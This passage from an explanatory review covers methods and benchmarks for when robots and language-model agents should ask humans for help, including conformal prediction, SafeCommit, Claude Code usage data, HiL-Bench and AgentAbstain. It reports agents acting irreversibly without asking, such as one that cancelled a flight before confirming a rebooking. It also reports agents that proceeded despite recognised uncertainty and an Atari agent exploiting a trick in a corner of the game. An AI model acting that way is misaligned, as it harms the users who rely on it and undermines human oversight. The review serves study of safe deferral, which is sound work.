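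More recent work on real robots also tries to reduce how much people have to watch them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a program that learns when to take over from a robot's policy, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A human remains ready to take over if needed.

### Yielding to an expert in an unfamiliar environment

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when a program should hand control to an expert. A "novice" program that has mastered one set of tasks is tested on a different set, such as mazes of another size. At each step, the method lets either the novice or the expert act. The expert is another program, which the novice never interacts with during training. The 19 test environments include grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm.

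Each step the expert takes carries a penalty, set as a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert averages 1 per step and the fraction is 0.4, a novice that always yields to the expert ends up with 0.6 per step. The score combines the results for a range of these fractions.

The methods included three kinds of simple rule:

- yielding at random with a fixed probability
- yielding when the novice is unsure, for example when its two most probable actions are almost equally probable
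- yielding when the situation is far from the training situations, as measured by a neural network.

The researchers set the probability or threshold by training a weaker novice and having the real novice play the expert, because they couldn't practise with the actual expert.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Yielding at random did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Rules based on the novice's confidence did significantly better than the novelty detector in ten environments.

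The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train near-ideal rules with full access to the expert and the test environment. These scored substantially higher than the simple rules in ten of the 19 environments, and the gap was most noticeable in the video games and robot-arm tasks. Better thresholds for the simple rules usually made little difference, so the main problem was that the rules were too simple. The near-ideal rules also worked better in 15 environments when they used the raw observations and not just the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a program trained only to act alone may not produce useful signs of its own uncertainty.

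These results are a reason to be cautious about designs that rely on detecting novelty, but they don't refute the distance test. The novelty detector measured how far a situation was from the centre of all the training situations, rather than from the nearest one where a mentor took the same action, and it didn't learn from the expert's answers.

The score also measures average reward, which is a poor guide to safety. In Heaven or Hell, a novice that yields at random on 10% of steps has a 10% chance of yielding at the one step that matters. If it guesses when it doesn't yield, it ends in Hell 45% of the time. The same novice could do well in a video game that restarts after every loss.

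### Asking when several plans remain plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave robots a rule for asking that comes with a statistical guarantee. The robot follows spoken or written instructions, which may be ambiguous:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each of the five options a probability.
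3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If it has kept exactly one, it carries that one out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning any confidence score into a guaranteed error rate. The researchers collect calibration cases, for which they know the right option, and record the probability that the model gave it. Suppose they have 99 cases and want the robot to succeed 85% of the time. They sort the 99 probabilities and use the 15th lowest as the threshold. If a new case comes from the same source, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 15% chance of falling below the threshold.

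Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and somebody tells the delivery robot to leave a parcel "at the entrance". If the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the front door and 0.35 to the side door, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.15, the robot goes to the front door.

The guarantee doesn't require a good language model. In a test with kitchen tasks, the robot's planner asked for help in 67% of cases when it used Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, it asked in 86% of cases and still reached the target success rate. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the correct step to which the model gave the lowest probability in each task, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

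In one test, a robot arm had to sort toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences. It completed 74% of tasks in 50 trials, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked on 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule for deciding when to ask had the same rate of correct plans but asked on 72% of steps.

An error rate of 25% is far too high for catastrophes, and lower rates require many more calibration cases. By the formula Ren and colleagues use, 400 cases cannot guarantee an error rate below about 1.1% with 99% confidence, unless the robot asks every time. Guaranteeing a rate of one error in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 46,000 cases. The researchers took an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so labelling 46,000 at that speed would take about 170 hours.

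The guarantee also holds only on average. If 1% of cases are dangerous, a robot can fail in all of them and still meet a 95% success target. Like the theorems, the guarantee depends on the person answering correctly.

The biggest difference from the theorems is that the method assumes new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose all the calibration cases are from dry days, and the language model is 95% sure that the robot should take the ramp in the rain. The robot takes the ramp without asking, because the method doesn't check whether rain is new. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that conformal guarantees "collapse" once conditions change. Their method for planning a robot's movements allows for some mismatch between the data and a model of the new environment, and it stayed safe under several kinds of change in a simulator.

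Other successors try to ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options reach the threshold, and reports fewer requests for help than earlier methods. This saves the user work, but a shorter list of options does not provide protection in situations unlike the calibration cases.

### SafeCommit

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a language-model agent may act on its stored memories. Suppose the agent remembers that a folder contains temporary files it may delete. That may still be true, or a colleague may have started keeping shared results there. SafeCommit scores each possibility using factors such as the age and source of the memory and its agreement with current observations. It drops the possibilities that score worse than a calibrated threshold and allows an action only if it is safe under all the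 others.

If no action passes, SafeCommit looks for a harmless check, such as finding out who owns the folder, that could rule out the readings blocking an action. If no check is worth making, the agent waits, asks for approval or gives up. The design applies the rule "act only if no possible world makes this fatal" to a short list of worlds. If the list includes the true world with a probability of at least 95%, the chance of an unsafe action is at most 5%.

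Akewar and Ranjan tested this with a target of 5% in ten runs of 4,000 simulated episodes each:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the most plausible reading | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Checks one reading at random, then acts | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

A single random check already reduces unsafe actions from 41.2% to 4.8%, which makes the drop to 2.6% less impressive. The experiment is also weak evidence about real agents. The simulator contains no language model. Each episode has three to six readings and three possible actions, the checks always give the right answer, and the program has exact information about which actions are safe under each reading. The calibration and test episodes come from the same generator. Akewar and Ranjan call the experiment a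 proof of concept.

The agent never deferred when checks were available, so the main test gives little evidence of whether it would defer when it should. In a further test, the researchers left the true reading off the list in about 10% of episodes. Unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, and the agent still never deferred. After the checks had eliminated the alternatives, a harmful action counted as safe under all the remaining false readings. Kosoy's agent has the same weakness when the truth is missing from its list.

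The guarantee covers one decision at a time. If each decision carries a 2.6% risk, the chance of getting through 100 independent decisions safely is about 7%. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions, but they leave guarantees for long tasks to future work.

### Do deployed agents ask at the right moments?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data from about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. It made 35% of its stops to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% to get approval or confirmation before an action.

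These figures show that the agent asks more often when tasks are harder, but they don't show whether it asks when it should. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also used Claude to classify the sessions.

Users become less likely to approve each action as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well for programming, where people can undo most mistakes, but it comes too late when a mistake is irreversible.

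Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all actions, but this average doesn't show whether anyone looked at the irreversible ones beforehand.

Benchmarks can test the timing of questions directly, because their designers know what information is missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might require counting "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, which gives the missing fact only if the question is about it.

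Four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts and GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14%. Some models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while others asked vague questions or recognised their uncertainty and went ahead anyway.

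Most of the missing facts became apparent only during the work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of what it needs to know. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw just the task description and couldn't explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the missing facts. Models can seemingly be trained to ask better questions, since Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about the missing facts, and it improved even on the type of task it hadn't trained on.

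Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents stop before doing something they shouldn't. They built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score 0%, and one that chooses at random could not exceed 25%. Models that were better at solving tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

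Some agents recognised the problem only after causing harm. One agent, told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat was available and reported the failure. This left the traveller without a flight. The theorems rule out this kind of error by requiring the agent to decide before every action whether to ask, whereas a language-model agent decides for itself when to consider the question.

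Both benchmarks contain far more reasons to ask or stop than ordinary work does, and Trinh and colleagues excluded tasks that the models could often solve without help. The scores therefore don't measure how often deployed agents fail. The scores also date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Failures too rare to observe

None of these tests included enough runs to establish a very low risk. If an agent completes n independent runs without a catastrophe, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the risk per run is below about 3/n. Fifty robot-arm trials without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a risk of about 6% per trial. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a million steps requires a risk of about one in 100 million per step, and demonstrating that would take about 300 million steps without a catastrophe.

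The results of even such a long test would apply only to similar conditions. If Saunders and colleagues had stopped their first Road Runner test after 15 million frames, they would have seen a low death rate with a few brief spikes. They would have missed the trick in the corner, which the agent learned about a million frames later and then used repeatedly.

The assumptions behind a guarantee can be easier to test than the guarantee itself. For an agent with a distance test, researchers could measure how often an expert's answer in one situation would be harmful in a nearby one. For SafeCommit, Akewar and Ranjan recommend checking which dangerous possibilities are missing from the list of readings. One counterexample is enough to show an assumption is false, and researchers can look for it in a simulator or past records without waiting for an accident.
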